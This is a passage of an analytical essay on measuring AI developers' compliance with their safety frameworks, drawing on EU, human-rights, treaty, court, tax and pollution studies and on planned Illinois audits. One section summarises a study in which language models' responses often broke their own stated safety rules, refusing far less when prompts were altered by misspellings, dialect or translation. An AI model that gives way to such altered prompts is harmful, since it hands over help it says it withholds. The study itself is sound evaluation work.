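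Record-keeping also affected the numbers. Between 1978 and 1999 the Commission sent 5,762 reasoned opinions, its first official statement that a government has broken the law. Its annual reports list only 4,241 of them individually, because they leave out cases closed before the end of the year. Of the 438 cases that had reached this stage in 1999, the Commission closed or merged 122 that year, and 104 of those concerned late national legislation. Such breaches are among the easiest to detect, but they are also easy to fix, so a researcher who used the lists would miss many of them. Complaints in one policy area also fell from 382 to 34 in a year after the responsible department changed its name and remit from "Internal Market and Industrial Affairs" to "Industry".

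A country's ranking can also depend on the stage at which a study counts a breach. Portugal received 10.8 per cent of the first letters, the third-highest share, but the annual reports list no court judgments against it. Italy's share rose from 11.6 per cent of letters to 30.4 per cent of judgments. Börzel writes that Portugal works hard to keep cases out of court. The reports are also missing some judgments, since they list six cases in which Portugal was slow to obey one. Even so, a study that counted only the listed judgments would make Portugal look like a model member state. AI developers have a similar reason to settle disputes before a regulator makes a formal finding.

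Börzel found no obvious sign that detection was better in some countries than in others. Denmark and the Netherlands had good monitoring systems but produced few complaints, while Greece and Spain had weaker systems and produced many. This is only slight reassurance about comparisons between countries, because a count of complaints can't separate how often a country breaks rules from how likely each breach is to be noticed. Denmark may have produced few complaints because it broke few rules, even if outsiders were more likely to notice each breach.

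The EU evidence supports the claim that recorded breaches depend on enforcement effort and on how easily officials can see the conduct, but it is weaker evidence about vagueness. The duty to notify the Commission by a certain date is precise, and the Commission can see whether a government has met it, while improper application of a directive is hidden and often a matter of judgement as well. Either visibility or precision could explain the difference in recorded cases, and the Commission's statistics don't separate the two.

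### Human-rights monitoring

Researchers often compare repression across countries using scores that rate annual human-rights reports, as the Societal Violence Scale does, rather than the countries themselves. The reports come from monitors such as the US State Department and Amnesty International. In *Information Effects and Human Rights Data* (2013), Clark and Sikkink warned that better information could make a government's record look worse even if its conduct had not changed.

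Suppose a country's police torture 100 people a year and monitors learn of 20 cases. Ten years later, the police torture 50 people a year, but local human-rights groups have grown, so monitors learn of 30 cases. The recorded number has risen by half even though torture has halved.

Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, argued that something similar had happened worldwide. The usual scores showed no improvement over about 35 years, which Fariss attributed to monitors looking harder for abuse, looking in more places and classifying more acts as abuse. His statistical model allowed the standard behind the annual reports to become stricter over time, but assumed that records of mass killings reflected a constant standard. With that adjustment, the scores showed that respect for human rights had improved.

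Monitors find a larger share of abuses when they look harder and in more places. Separately, they may change what they classify as abuse, which depends partly on vague wording. International law prohibits "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment", for example, and monitors may come to apply those words to prison conditions they once passed over. A prison that never changed its practices would then be recorded as in breach. As with "appropriate" safeguards, it is hard to say whether the prison had been in breach all along or the wording had left the question open. A vague rule may look better kept only until someone starts to read it strictly.

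Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, challenged Fariss's result. They replaced the data on torture, political imprisonment and other lesser abuses with random numbers, and his model still produced the same improvement. The trend therefore came from the records of mass killings. When they gave all the indicators similar influence, they found no improvement. Fariss defended his conclusion in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* (2019).

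The random-number test is a serious objection to the claim that human rights in general have improved. Mass killings could have become rarer while torture stayed as common as before. But the objection doesn't show that the unadjusted scores are reliable over time, which would require monitors to have kept the same access and standards for decades. The dispute is mainly about the size of the correction and what it implies for the trend. It doesn't affect the narrower point that a closer or stricter monitor can record more abuse without any change in conduct.

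The same problem may soon affect records of compliance with AI safety frameworks. When annual audits begin in Illinois in 2028, recorded breaches could rise even if compliance doesn't change, because auditors can see inside the companies. To check whether compliance had worsened, a researcher could score the years before and after audits begin from public sources alone, and report the auditors' findings separately. The comparison would still be imperfect, because published audit summaries would add to the public record.

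### Language models and their own rules

A study that observed all the relevant conduct would rule out visibility as an explanation for differences in recorded breach. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules* (Mittal, 2026) comes close. It asked four language models to state their safety rules for 45 kinds of harmful request, such as requests for help with copyright infringement. It then sent the models requests of each kind and compared their responses with their stated rules.

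Mittal divided the rules into three main types. An absolute rule allows no exceptions. A conditional rule allows the model to help in specified circumstances. Under an adaptive rule, the model's response also depends on how the user frames the request, for instance as fiction. Mittal labelled cases "opaque" if the rule was too vague to test or the model wouldn't state one, and left them out of the scores.

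Adaptive rules scored best in all four models. For GPT-4.1, responses matched adaptive rules about 64 per cent of the time and absolute rules about 32 per cent of the time. It would be tempting to conclude that flexible rules look better kept even when nothing is hidden. But the scores and violation counts imply that the study tested the types of rule very differently:

| GPT-4.1's rules | Kinds of request | Score | Violations | Implied responses scored per kind of request |
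|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 9 | 32.4% | about 1,200 | about 200 |
| Conditional | 4 | 31.7% | about 560 | about 205 |
| Adaptive | 32 | 63.6% | about 110 | about 10 |

The last column is the number of violations divided by the failure rate and then by the number of kinds of request. For each kind of request, the test set contains 10 original prompts and 200 versions altered by changes such as misspellings, dialect or translation. GPT-4.1 refused 67 per cent of the originals but 23 per cent of the altered versions. Judging by these figures, the study seems to have scored adaptive rules on little more than the originals, and the other rules mostly on the altered versions. The adaptive rules' lead may therefore come entirely from an easier test.

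Comparing absolute rules with conditional ones (those with exceptions) is fairer, because the number of responses per kind of request was similar. The scores were close for GPT-4.1, for Llama-3.3-70B (21 per cent for absolute rules and 18 for conditional ones) and for o4-mini (78 per cent for both). The difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-V3.1, which did better on absolute rules (26 per cent against 12). Conditional rules therefore had no advantage when the conduct was visible.

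That is weak evidence about vague wording, since a rule with exceptions can be precise. The models also chose which type of rule to state for each kind of request, so differences in subject could hide or create an effect of wording. Mittal expected a refusal for every one of these prompts, whichever type of rule the model had stated. This ruled out the usual defence of a vague promise, that the conduct fell within its wording.

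The rules most relevant to vagueness are the opaque ones that the study dropped. o4-mini had 13 of them, although at least one was a refusal to describe the policy. Its published score of 80 per cent covers only the other 32 rules. Mittal also gives a score with a penalty for opacity, 56.8 per cent, which is equivalent to counting all 13 as broken. Counting them as kept would give about 86 per cent.

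Even the number of opaque rules was uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models in the study, first classified the rules by type. When GPT-4o repeated the task, it classified 13 of o4-mini's rules as opaque that DeepSeek had classified as absolute. If the 13 rules that DeepSeek had classified as opaque also stayed opaque, the study could have scored only 19 of o4-mini's 45 rules, even with every response on record.

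## Whether vague commitments are simply easier to keep

A high compliance rate for vague provisions may be accurate. Vague wording often permits more conduct than precise wording on the same subject, so developers have fewer ways to breach it.

Suppose 100 developers revise their safety frameworks. Seventy publish the revision within 30 days, 20 take between 31 and 60 days, and 10 never publish it. If all had promised to publish within 30 days, compliance would be 70 per cent. If all had promised to publish "within a reasonable time", and a fair reading of that allows 60 days, compliance would be 90 per cent. Anyone can check the dates, so no breach goes unrecorded and both figures are correct. But the developers behaved identically in both cases, so the higher figure doesn't show that the vaguer promise led to better conduct.

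### Treaties that ask for little

Political scientists had a similar argument about treaties in the 1990s. Some held that states generally comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them, and that most failures are problems to manage, not attempts to cheat. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good, but argued that this was because most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway.

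They compare the problem to judging school orchestras by their mistakes. A school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals make no difference, but her own orchestras may have switched to easier music.

How hard a treaty is to keep depends partly on what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, the extent to which the treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, a US–Soviet arms agreement, required cuts in launchers and bombers. But it also allowed each side to have 40 per cent more missiles with multiple warheads by 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Both sides could have complied fully with those limits and still built up their arsenals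 substantially.

AI developers have even more freedom to choose easy commitments, because they write their own frameworks without negotiating the terms with a rival. A developer that already tests every model for biological risks, and then promises to keep doing so, will probably have a perfect record. The record would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the promise had changed anything.

Downs and colleagues also used a simple model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent to show why depth matters. As the agreed cuts grow, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. If developers face similar temptations, they will break demanding provisions more often than easy ones unless someone enforces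 them. A fair comparison of vague and precise wording therefore needs provisions that are about equally demanding.

Vague provisions are not always less demanding than precise ones. SALT II set numerical limits that permitted a great deal. A developer that promises "a filter and an activity log" can install both and still leave a dangerous model poorly protected, which would breach a promise of "appropriate safeguards".

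The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was demanding, but some of its terms were vague. According to Downs and colleagues, scholars of arms control regard it as both the most ambitious agreement of its kind and the one with the most compliance problems. It did not define "naval base" or "fortification", so it was harder to tell whether Japan had broken its promise not to fortify certain islands. Its limits on ships were exact, but states still broke them. Two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than announced. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who argues that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. A count of the breaches known at the time would have made this treaty, too, look better kept than it was.

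### Clauses that leave the decision to the developer

The argument for accepting a high compliance score as accurate is strongest for discretionary provisions. Suppose a developer promises to apply "the safeguards that our leadership considers adequate". The leaders review a filter, honestly conclude that it is adequate, and have it installed. The developer has kept its promise even if every outside expert thinks the filter is poor, so a coder is right to score the provision as kept.

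Even so, a developer breaks such a clause if its leaders never reach a judgement or its staff ignore the leaders' judgement. It also breaks the clause if the leaders sign a statement that the filter is adequate after agreeing privately that it is useless, because "considers" implies a real belief. A clause about safeguards that the leadership "declares adequate" would permit this.

If 50 developers each made such a promise and the leaders of 10 never considered the question, true compliance would be at most 80 per cent, but a study of public documents would probably report 100 per cent.

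Bad faith is difficult to establish even from internal files, since people can persuade themselves of what suits them. Holden Karnofsky described heavy commercial pressure at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. Leaders who sincerely came to believe this under pressure would still comply with a clause that requires only their opinion. A score of "kept" would then be correct, even though the clause had failed to protect anyone.

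### Why vagueness can encourage defiance

Vague wording can also make breaches more common. *The Value of Vagueness* (Staton and Vanberg, 2008) uses game theory to explain why judges write vague opinions when these are less likely to lead to action. *Rational Remedies* (Staton and Romero, 2019) summarises the model and tests some of its predictions.

The court wants the government to change a policy, and it first chooses how clearly to word its order. The government prefers the existing policy but knows better than the court which measures would produce the result the court wants. It then decides how far to depart from what the court asked for.

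The public punishes a government that defies the court, and it punishes each further step of defiance more heavily when the order is clear, because people can more easily see what the government has failed to do. Open defiance may also damage the court's authority.

A clear order therefore puts more pressure on the government to comply, but it may tie officials to the wrong measures, and if they refuse, the public will see that they defied the court. A vague order lets officials use their own knowledge and hides likely defiance from the public, but it puts less pressure on them to comply.

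In the model, courts write vaguer orders when they are less sure how to achieve their aim. They write clearer orders when they disagree more with the government, unless they care above all about avoiding open defiance. Governments defy an order more when they dislike the policy more, when defiance would cause little public backlash, and when the order is vague.

Vague wording therefore lowers the detection probability, $d$, and, as with oil discharges at sea, less fear of detection can raise the breach rate, $b$. A simplified example shows how this affects a published score. Suppose each developer would gain something between $0 and $20 million by breaking a provision, with the gains spread evenly across that range, and would lose $20 million if a study recorded the breach. A developer that cares only about money breaks the provision when its gain exceeds $20 million multiplied by $d$. The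 share of developers that do so is $1 - d$, and measured compliance, with no false alarms, is

$$M = 1 - d(1-d)$$

| Detection probability | Breach rate | Measured compliance | True compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 91% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 91% | 10% |

A provision that nearly all developers keep and one that nearly all of them break would both score 91 per cent in a study. Real developers also comply for reasons other than fear of exposure, so these figures exaggerate the effect.

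A court writes rules for others and wants them to feel pressure, while a developer writes rules for itself and so has less reason to make them clear. Customers, investors or regulators may still reward a clear rule. Like a court, a developer may also be vague for an innocent reason, because it may not know which safeguards will work on next year's models.

### What happens to vague court orders

After the US Supreme Court prohibited racial segregation in public schools in 1954, it said schools should desegregate "with all deliberate speed". Nearly two decades later, many schools were still segregated. In *U.S. Supreme Court Opinions and their Audiences*, Black, Owens and colleagues use the phrase as an example of unclear language that went with poor compliance. They point out that it was hard to tell whether those carrying out the ruling had met the Court's goals, because nobody knew what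 the phrase meant.

Most systematic studies suggest the same. Spriggs (1996), in *The supreme court and federal administrative agencies*, examined every opinion from the 1953 to 1990 terms in which the Supreme Court reversed a federal agency's decision or sent it back. The opinion's specificity was one factor in how far the agency changed its policy. *The (Dis)Advantage of Certainty* (2014) cites that work as evidence that courts get better compliance from agencies when they write clearly and explicitly. But these agencies generally complied well. Spriggs (1997), in *Explaining federal bureaucratic compliance with supreme court opinions*, found little sign of defiance or evasion.

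*The (Dis)Advantage of Certainty* also reports a study of 2,772 appeals-court decisions that interpreted 110 Supreme Court opinions. Lower courts were more likely to follow an opinion with a larger share of words such as "always", "must" and "never". This is weaker evidence about vagueness, because a vague sentence such as "Companies must always act appropriately" would still score highly on certainty.

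The most useful numbers come from Staton and Romero's own study of 292 orders from 45 cases that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided between 2005 and 2009. In one case over the killing of prison inmates in Venezuela, the court gave the state a clear order to pay $75,000 for each of 37 victims. It also told the state to set up a human rights training programme for police and prison staff but left many details open, and Staton and Romero classed that order as vague.

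| | Clear or fairly clear orders | Vague orders |
|---|---|---|
| Orders in the compliance table | 204 | 85 |
| Court satisfied that the state had complied | 81 (40%) | 12 (14%) |
| Evidence of delay or resistance | 74% | 96% |

Two people coded the wording, and one of them never saw the compliance data. Their agreement was reasonable, with a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Vague wording was strongly linked to resistance, but its link with final compliance fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.072) after Staton and Romero corrected for the number of comparisons.

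Some of the gap may come from the scoring. The data count an order as unfulfilled unless the court was satisfied, so a state that had done enough under a vague order but could not prove it would count as non-compliant. The gap would close completely only if states had fulfilled 22 of the 73 vague orders counted as unfulfilled. That is possible, but it would mean the court had misjudged almost a third of them.

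Vague orders also tended to involve harder tasks, such as investigating a crime or changing a law, while clear ones often concerned payments. The estimated effect of clear wording shrank when Staton and Romero let task difficulty affect compliance directly in their model. In a typical case, the estimated chance of compliance was 78 per cent for simple tasks and 37 per cent for difficult ones. Only about half of the orders to investigate crimes were vague, so wording and difficulty did not coincide completely, but the study cannot fully separate their effects.

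These results show that vague obligations are not always easier to fulfil, but they don't refute the idea that developers' vague commitments are easy to keep. The court used vague wording for hard tasks and imposed it on states that had resisted change for years, whereas a developer can use vague wording to give itself an easy task.

#### The same orders in a count of complaints

The ranking depends heavily on how the court collected its evidence. Its staff followed up each order with the state, the victims' representatives and outside organisations. Most legal systems instead wait for someone to complain. Staton and Romero warn that complaints can miss much non-compliance, because victims may lack money, fear retaliation or be unsure what the order requires. Only that uncertainty comes directly from vague wording.

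Suppose researchers had relied on complaints about the same orders, and that complaints revealed 60 per cent of the failures to carry out clear orders and 25 per cent of those for vague ones. They would have recorded about 74 failures among the 204 clear orders and 18 among the 85 vague ones. Measured compliance would have been 64 per cent for clear orders and 79 per cent for vague ones, the reverse of the court's ranking. These detection rates are invented, but the ranking reverses whenever failures to carry out vague orders are less than about 70 per cent as likely to be detected as failures to carry out clear ones.

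Unlike most coders, the court could also clarify an order when a dispute arose. It could therefore reach a verdict on wording that might have left an outside researcher unable to decide.

### When critics read too much into a promise

Vague wording can also make a provision look worse kept than it is. A critic who believes no company should release a certain kind of model may call any safeguards on it "inappropriate", however good they are. A tracker that records every such allegation as a breach will have a higher false alarm rate, $f$, for vague provisions. When developers keep most of those provisions, even a few false allegations can outnumber the breaches the tracker misses, as false positives did in the HIV example.

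In a milder example from trade law, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allowed a country to start a dispute if it believed that another had denied it a benefit it expected from the agreement. Downs and colleagues note that the drafters deliberately did not limit disputes to conduct that the text explicitly prohibited. A complaint could therefore be legitimate even if no country had broken a specific rule, so a count of complaints would be a poor measure of compliance.

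Staton and Vanberg's model assumes that vague wording shields a government from blame. This is plausible when the public gives the government the benefit of the doubt, but hostile observers may assume a breach instead. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that a company and its critics can read the same provision very differently. Researchers who score compliance can limit both missed breaches and false findings of breach by recording the reading they used and checking whether another reasonable reading would change the score.

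### Three tests

An audit with full access to a developer's files could help show whether a score is accurate, inflated by missed breaches, or dependent on wording too vague to determine what counts as a breach. If the earlier score included no false alarms, a complete and correct audit would lower it by $b(1-d)$, where $b$ is the breach rate and $d$ is the share of breaches detected. This reduction cannot exceed the breach rate. If developers rarely break vague provisions because those provisions demand little, the audit can therefore lower the score only slightly, however poor the earlier evidence was.

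Where the wording doesn't settle the matter, the score depends on which coder does the work, even with full access. If public evidence puts compliance with a set of vague provisions at 90 per cent, the predictions are:

| Reason for the high score | Score after the audit | Two independent coders with full access |
|---|---|---|
| The provisions demand little | Stays close to 90% | Agree that developers kept nearly all of them |
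| Studies missed many breaches | Falls clearly | Agree on which ones developers broke |
| The wording leaves many cases open | Varies with the coder | Continue to disagree |

All three can be true of different provisions in the same framework. Suppose public evidence shows 10 breaches among 100 vague provisions, and two coders then examine the full record. They agree that the developer kept 60 and broke 18, and they disagree about the other 22, which may have no correct answer. The coders have found at least 8 new breaches, and true compliance among the 78 provisions they agree on is 77 per cent.

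Disagreement among coders is evidence of vague wording only if they have seen the relevant facts. Wang and colleagues' scorers often disagreed about the White House commitments, but they worked from public documents, so some of their disagreement may have come from missing information. Another possible cause is careless coding, which researchers can check for by giving the same coders a set of precise provisions, on which careful coders should nearly always agree.

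A provision can also keep a high score after an audit because coders are reluctant to call anything "inappropriate", even when they have proof of poor conduct. Two equally reluctant coders will agree, so checking their agreement won't reveal the problem. To guard against this, coders should write down what conduct would break each provision before they see the evidence. If they can describe many plausible breaches and the audit finds none, the developer has probably kept a meaningful promise. If they can hardly think of any, the provision demands little.

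Another check is whether the developer was already doing everything the provision requires before it made the promise. If it was, a high score is accurate but gives little information about the promise's effect, as with the treaties that Downs and colleagues describe.

Developers may also behave better once they expect an audit. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could find few breaches of vague provisions because developers started keeping those provisions after the law passed in 2026. To test whether earlier scores were too high, auditors would need to examine records from the period those scores covered.

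## Estimating the breaches that nobody recorded

Until auditors check safety frameworks against the companies' own files, researchers can only estimate how many breaches have gone unrecorded. Tax authorities and pollution regulators have long had the same problem, because they know they miss some violations but not how many.

### Modelling breach and detection together

*Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) models such cases with two equations. One gives the probability $F$ that an organisation breaks a rule, which may depend on its size or on the cost of compliance. The other gives the probability $G$ that an inspector detects the breach if there is one, which may depend on the inspector's experience. $F$ and $G$ correspond to the earlier $b$ and $d$, but each case has its own values.

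A recorded breach requires both a breach and its detection. If the two are independent once the equations have accounted for the measured characteristics, its probability is $FG$. Every other case has probability $1 - FG$, which combines two possibilities that look the same in the records. Either the organisation kept the rule, or it broke the rule and the inspector missed it:

$$1 - FG = (1-F) + F(1-G)$$

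Multiplying these probabilities across all cases gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole set of records:

$$L = \prod_{\text{recorded}} F_iG_i \prod_{\text{all others}} (1 - F_iG_i)$$

A computer then finds the coefficients in the two equations that make $L$ as large as possible. The basic method assumes there are no false alarms.

We can estimate only the product of $F$ and $G$ from the records. In the earlier invented example, a study recorded breaches of 10 per cent of the vague provisions. That result is equally likely if developers broke 40 per cent of the provisions and the study detected a quarter of the breaches, if they broke 20 per cent and it detected half, or if they broke 10 per cent and it detected all of them.

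To tell these apart, researchers need something that changes the chance of detection without changing the conduct, such as differences in inspectors' skill. Suppose a study randomly assigns similar provisions to two inspectors, and the first records breaches of 24 per cent of hers while the second records breaches of 12 per cent of his. Because the assignment was random, developers should have broken about the same share in both groups, so the first inspector must be about twice as likely to find a given breach.

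That comparison gives only a ratio. The breach rate is 24 per cent if the better inspector finds everything, and 48 per cent if she finds half. Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, warns that absolute levels are harder to estimate than relative ones. If the probabilities of breach and detection both follow exponential curves, researchers cannot determine the level from the data. Other curves allow an estimate, but it depends partly on which curve the researcher chooses.

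The wording of a provision can't substitute for the inspectors, because it may affect breach as well as detection. In the invented example, developers broke vague provisions twice as often as precise ones, but the study recorded breaches of 18 per cent of precise provisions and 10 per cent of vague ones. A researcher who assumed that wording affects only detection would conclude that developers broke both kinds equally often. One who assumed that it affects only breach would conclude that they broke vague provisions little more than half as often as precise ones. The equations for breach and detection must therefore both include wording, and something else has to vary detection within each group.

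Press attention would be a poor choice for this, since reporters look hardest at companies they already suspect. An audit announced in advance would also be a poor choice, since it may change how the company behaves.

### Tax examiners of differing skill

Feinstein's 1991 study used data on individual examiners to separate tax evasion from its detection. The data covered 2,267 returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985, all from the US tax authority's research audits in four districts. For each year, Feinstein estimated a detection rate for each of the 43 examiners who had handled at least 15 of the returns. Some of these examiners found underreported income on about a quarter of their returns, and others on more than 90 per cent.

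Part of that spread could arise because some examiners received more dishonest taxpayers, so the model also accounted for the filer's income, marital status, business ownership and other characteristics. It allowed for the possibility that an examiner found only part of the income a taxpayer had hidden, whereas earlier versions of the method assumed examiners found all of it or none.

The average examiner found about half of the hidden income. To estimate the total, Feinstein multiplied the amount examiners found by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, with 90 per cent confidence intervals from roughly 1.6 to 2.4. The resulting estimate of all unpaid tax for 1987 was $83.7 billion, close to the tax authority's $84.9 billion, reached by a different method. The estimates agreed partly because Feinstein used the authority's figures for companies and for people who filed no return. For the individual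 filers in the study, the two estimates were about $66 billion and $67 billion.

Other results were less reassuring. False deductions leave a paper trail, so examiners should find them more easily than hidden income, but the estimated detection rate was slightly lower for deductions. The estimated rate for the best examiners ranged from about 75 per cent to over 90 per cent, depending on the version of the model. Feinstein also assumed that examiners never alleged evasion where there was none, although Long had warned that auditors sometimes make claims that would fail in court.

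In 1985, people in an occupational group that included public administrators and lawyers were significantly less likely than average to evade tax, which was not true in 1982. Feinstein suggests that changes in tax law may have removed "gray areas" that this group had been better placed to use, or that their attitudes may have changed. If the first explanation is right, clearer rules changed people's conduct as well as making breaches easier to recognise.

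### Polluters and the officials who report them

In *Compliance Bias and Environmental (In)Justice*, Konisky and Reenock applied the method to the US Clean Air Act. They analysed 153,580 records from 2001 to 2004, each covering one industrial site for one year, and checked whether state officials had listed the site as a serious violator.

To separate breach from detection, Konisky and Reenock used the rank of the official who had to sign enforcement actions. In Tennessee the head of the agency usually signed them, while in South Carolina civil servants five levels lower could do so. Konisky and Reenock argue that companies mostly don't know who signs, so the signer's rank should affect what officials record but not how much companies pollute.

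Konisky and Reenock estimated that sites in areas with a larger Hispanic population were more likely to break the law and that officials were less likely to record it. They found no such pattern for African American areas. A 10-point rise in the Hispanic share of the local population went with about 140 more undetected violators nationwide where senior managers signed, compared with about 80 more where field officers did. Their explanation is that legislators judge agencies by their compliance rates, which gives managers a reason to overlook violations where residents are least able to expose them. An AI company that reports its own compliance rate would have a similar incentive.

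These estimates deserve some caution because the study also assumed that recent punishment affects only detection, but a site that officials punished last year may be a habitual violator. Several characteristics also have effects of almost equal size and opposite sign in the equations for violation and detection. Companies may break the law more where officials look less, as the theory predicts, but a model can also produce this pattern when the data contain little information for separating violation from detection.

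Konisky and Reenock could reasonably assume that false alarms were very rare, because the violations they studied were mostly major breaches of emission standards. Nobody could assume the same about a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. The public record on safety frameworks also contains only about half a dozen disputes, far too few for this method.

### Full audits of a random sample

A few thorough audits could reveal more than a statistical model of sparse data. Researchers would score all the provisions from public evidence, then have auditors with full access rescore a random sample.

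Suppose, with invented figures, that a study covers 400 vague and 400 precise provisions and auditors re-examine 50 of each.

| | Vague | Precise |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches the study recorded among all 400 | 40 | 72 |
| Provisions the auditors re-examined | 50 | 50 |
| Breaches the auditors found | 20 | 10 |
| Of these, breaches the study had already recorded | 5 | 9 |
| Estimated breach rate | 40% | 20% |
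| Estimated detection probability | 25% | 90% |
| Estimated breaches among all 400 | 160 | 80 |

The 20-point gap in breach rates has a margin of error of about 16 points, so 50 audits of each kind would be just enough to show that developers broke vague provisions more often. The detection probabilities are less certain, because they come from only 20 and 10 breaches.

The sample has to be random, because auditors who pick the provisions that look suspicious will overestimate the breach rate. They should also draw the sample after the conduct has taken place, because a developer that knows in advance which provisions will be checked can comply with those and neglect the rest.

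Even a thorough audit misses some breaches. In 1976 the US tax authority had examiners recheck some returns from its standard research audits, using information records that auditors did not normally see. According to Feinstein, the examiners found considerable evasion that the first audits had missed. From this and other studies, the authority derived multipliers for different kinds of income and deduction. These ranged from 1.0, where it assumed that audits missed nothing, to 3.28, where audits found less than a third of the evasion.

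Feinstein also suggests giving a set of reference cases to outstanding examiners and using their results to calibrate everyone else's. Researchers who study AI safety frameworks could similarly test coders on invented case files that contain known breaches. This would measure only $c$, the chance that a coder recognises a breach when the evidence is in front of them, but it would need no cooperation from developers.

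### Comparing two lists

Researchers can also estimate the number of missed breaches from the overlap between two independent lists. Suppose a watchdog finds 12 breaches of a framework, a team of academics finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. (These numbers are invented.) The watchdog found 6 of the academics' 10, which suggests that it finds about 60 per cent of all breaches. If its 12 are 60 per cent of the total, the total is 20:

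$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

The two lists contain 16 different breaches between them, so the estimate implies that both sources missed another 4.

This works only if a breach found by one source is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. That is doubtful for AI developers, because watchdogs and academics both rely heavily on what companies publish. If 20 breaches are visible in published documents and another 20 only in internal files, neither source can find the internal ones. The calculation then gives 20 when the true total is 40.

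The estimate would still be too low if a few hidden breaches leaked. If each source finds half of the visible breaches and a tenth of the hidden ones, each list will have 12 entries, and on average about 5 will be on both. That gives an estimate of about 28, when the true number is 40.

Vague wording creates the same kind of dependence. Coders in both groups will recognise blatant breaches but hesitate over borderline ones, so their lists overlap heavily on the easy cases and omit the same hard ones. The estimate will probably undercount breaches of vague provisions more than breaches of precise ones, so the vague provisions could still look better kept when they are not.

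Some errors raise the estimate instead. A journalist may drop a story that a watchdog has already covered, or the two lists may describe one breach so differently that nobody matches the entries. If the overlap fell from 6 to 3 for such reasons, the estimate would double to 40. Chance also matters with lists this short, since an overlap of 5 would give an estimate of 24 and an overlap of 7 would give about 17.

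The most useful second list would come from people who don't depend on the company's publications, such as its own staff or auditors with access to its files.

### Where the data could come from

#### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), developers above certain computing power and revenue thresholds must hire an auditor every year from January 2028. These details come from the text the state senate passed in May 2026, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no later amendment.

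DLA Piper (2026) notes that the audit covers the law's section on safety frameworks. That section requires developers to publish their frameworks and comply with them, so auditors will have to examine conduct. The developer must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but can restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

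The law requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and to describe any "material deviations", the developer's internal controls and the method of the audit. It does not require a finding on each provision. Both quoted terms are vague, so two auditors who saw the same breach could disagree about whether it belonged in the report.

A compliance rate also depends on its denominator. Suppose an auditor's report on a framework with 60 provisions lists 3 material deviations. Counting every other provision as kept gives 95 per cent compliance. But if the auditor tested only 20 provisions, the rate among those is 85 per cent. Both figures may also leave out smaller breaches.

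The developer, not the auditor, publishes the results, and has 30 days after receiving the report to post a high-level summary and a redacted copy. According to the National Law Review article cited earlier, state authorities will get the full reports, but under the act developers send them the redacted copy and may make redactions even when officials ask for access. The act also mentions unredacted reports in the state's possession, so officials may obtain some, but those reports will be exempt from the public records law.

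An auditor and a developer could agree to go beyond what the law requires and publish a table listing every provision, whether the auditor tested it, and the result. Researchers could then count how many of the breaches the auditor found were already in the trackers' records. They could count separately for vague and precise provisions, as they must to estimate observability bias.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

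In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments.

METR's six-person team has Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material. Another evaluator, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has much less freedom. It is reviewing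 one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different promise, which AI companies made in an accord signed at the White House in September, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

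Both programmes are voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

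Checking compliance is also not the main purpose of these programmes. METR will assess risk, which can be low even when a developer has broken a promise and high even when it has kept them all. Evaluators with this much access could still check and, if their agreements allowed, report whether a required review took place.

Evaluators with access may not be able to tell whether a model has passed a capability threshold either. Companies and outside evaluators told NPR that evaluation science is far from able to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

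#### Staff and incident reports

Employees can see breaches that no published document mentions. SB 315 protects staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation by the developer if they report a violation of the act to state or federal authorities, or to certain people within the company. Breaking a promise in the framework would be such a violation, since the act requires developers to comply with their frameworks. The company must also offer an anonymous internal channel and report on the disclosures to its directors every quarter.

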